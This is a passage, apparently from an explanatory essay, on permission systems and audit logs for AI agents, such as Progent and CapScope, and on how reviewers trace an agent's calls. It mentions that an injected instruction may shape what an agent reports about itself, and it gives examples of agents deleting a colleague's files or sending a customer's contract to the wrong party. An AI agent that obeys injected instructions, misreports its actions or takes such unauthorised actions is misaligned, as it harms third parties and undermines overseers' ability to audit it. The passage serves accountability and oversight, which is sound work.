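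Written permissions make this kind of review easier. With Progent, an investigator can find the exact rule that allowed a call and see whether the system added it during the task. CapScope's logs let Bouras and colleagues trace two failed repairs to a permission missing from the initial list. Decisions by Wu and colleagues' predictor would be harder to review, because it may refuse a request based partly on what similar users chose. Wu and colleagues recommend letting users revoke permissions and correct the system's mistakes.

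Reviewers also need an explanation that doesn't come from the agent, since an injected instruction may have shaped what the agent reports. Parkinson and colleagues propose building it from facts the permission system has recorded itself, such as the task, the access requested and the kinds of data already accessed in the session.

All these remedies are for the agent's user or owner. A colleague whose files the agent deleted, or a customer whose contract it sent to someone else, usually can't see the log. They have to ask the company, which can answer only if it kept a record and gave someone the authority to overrule the software.
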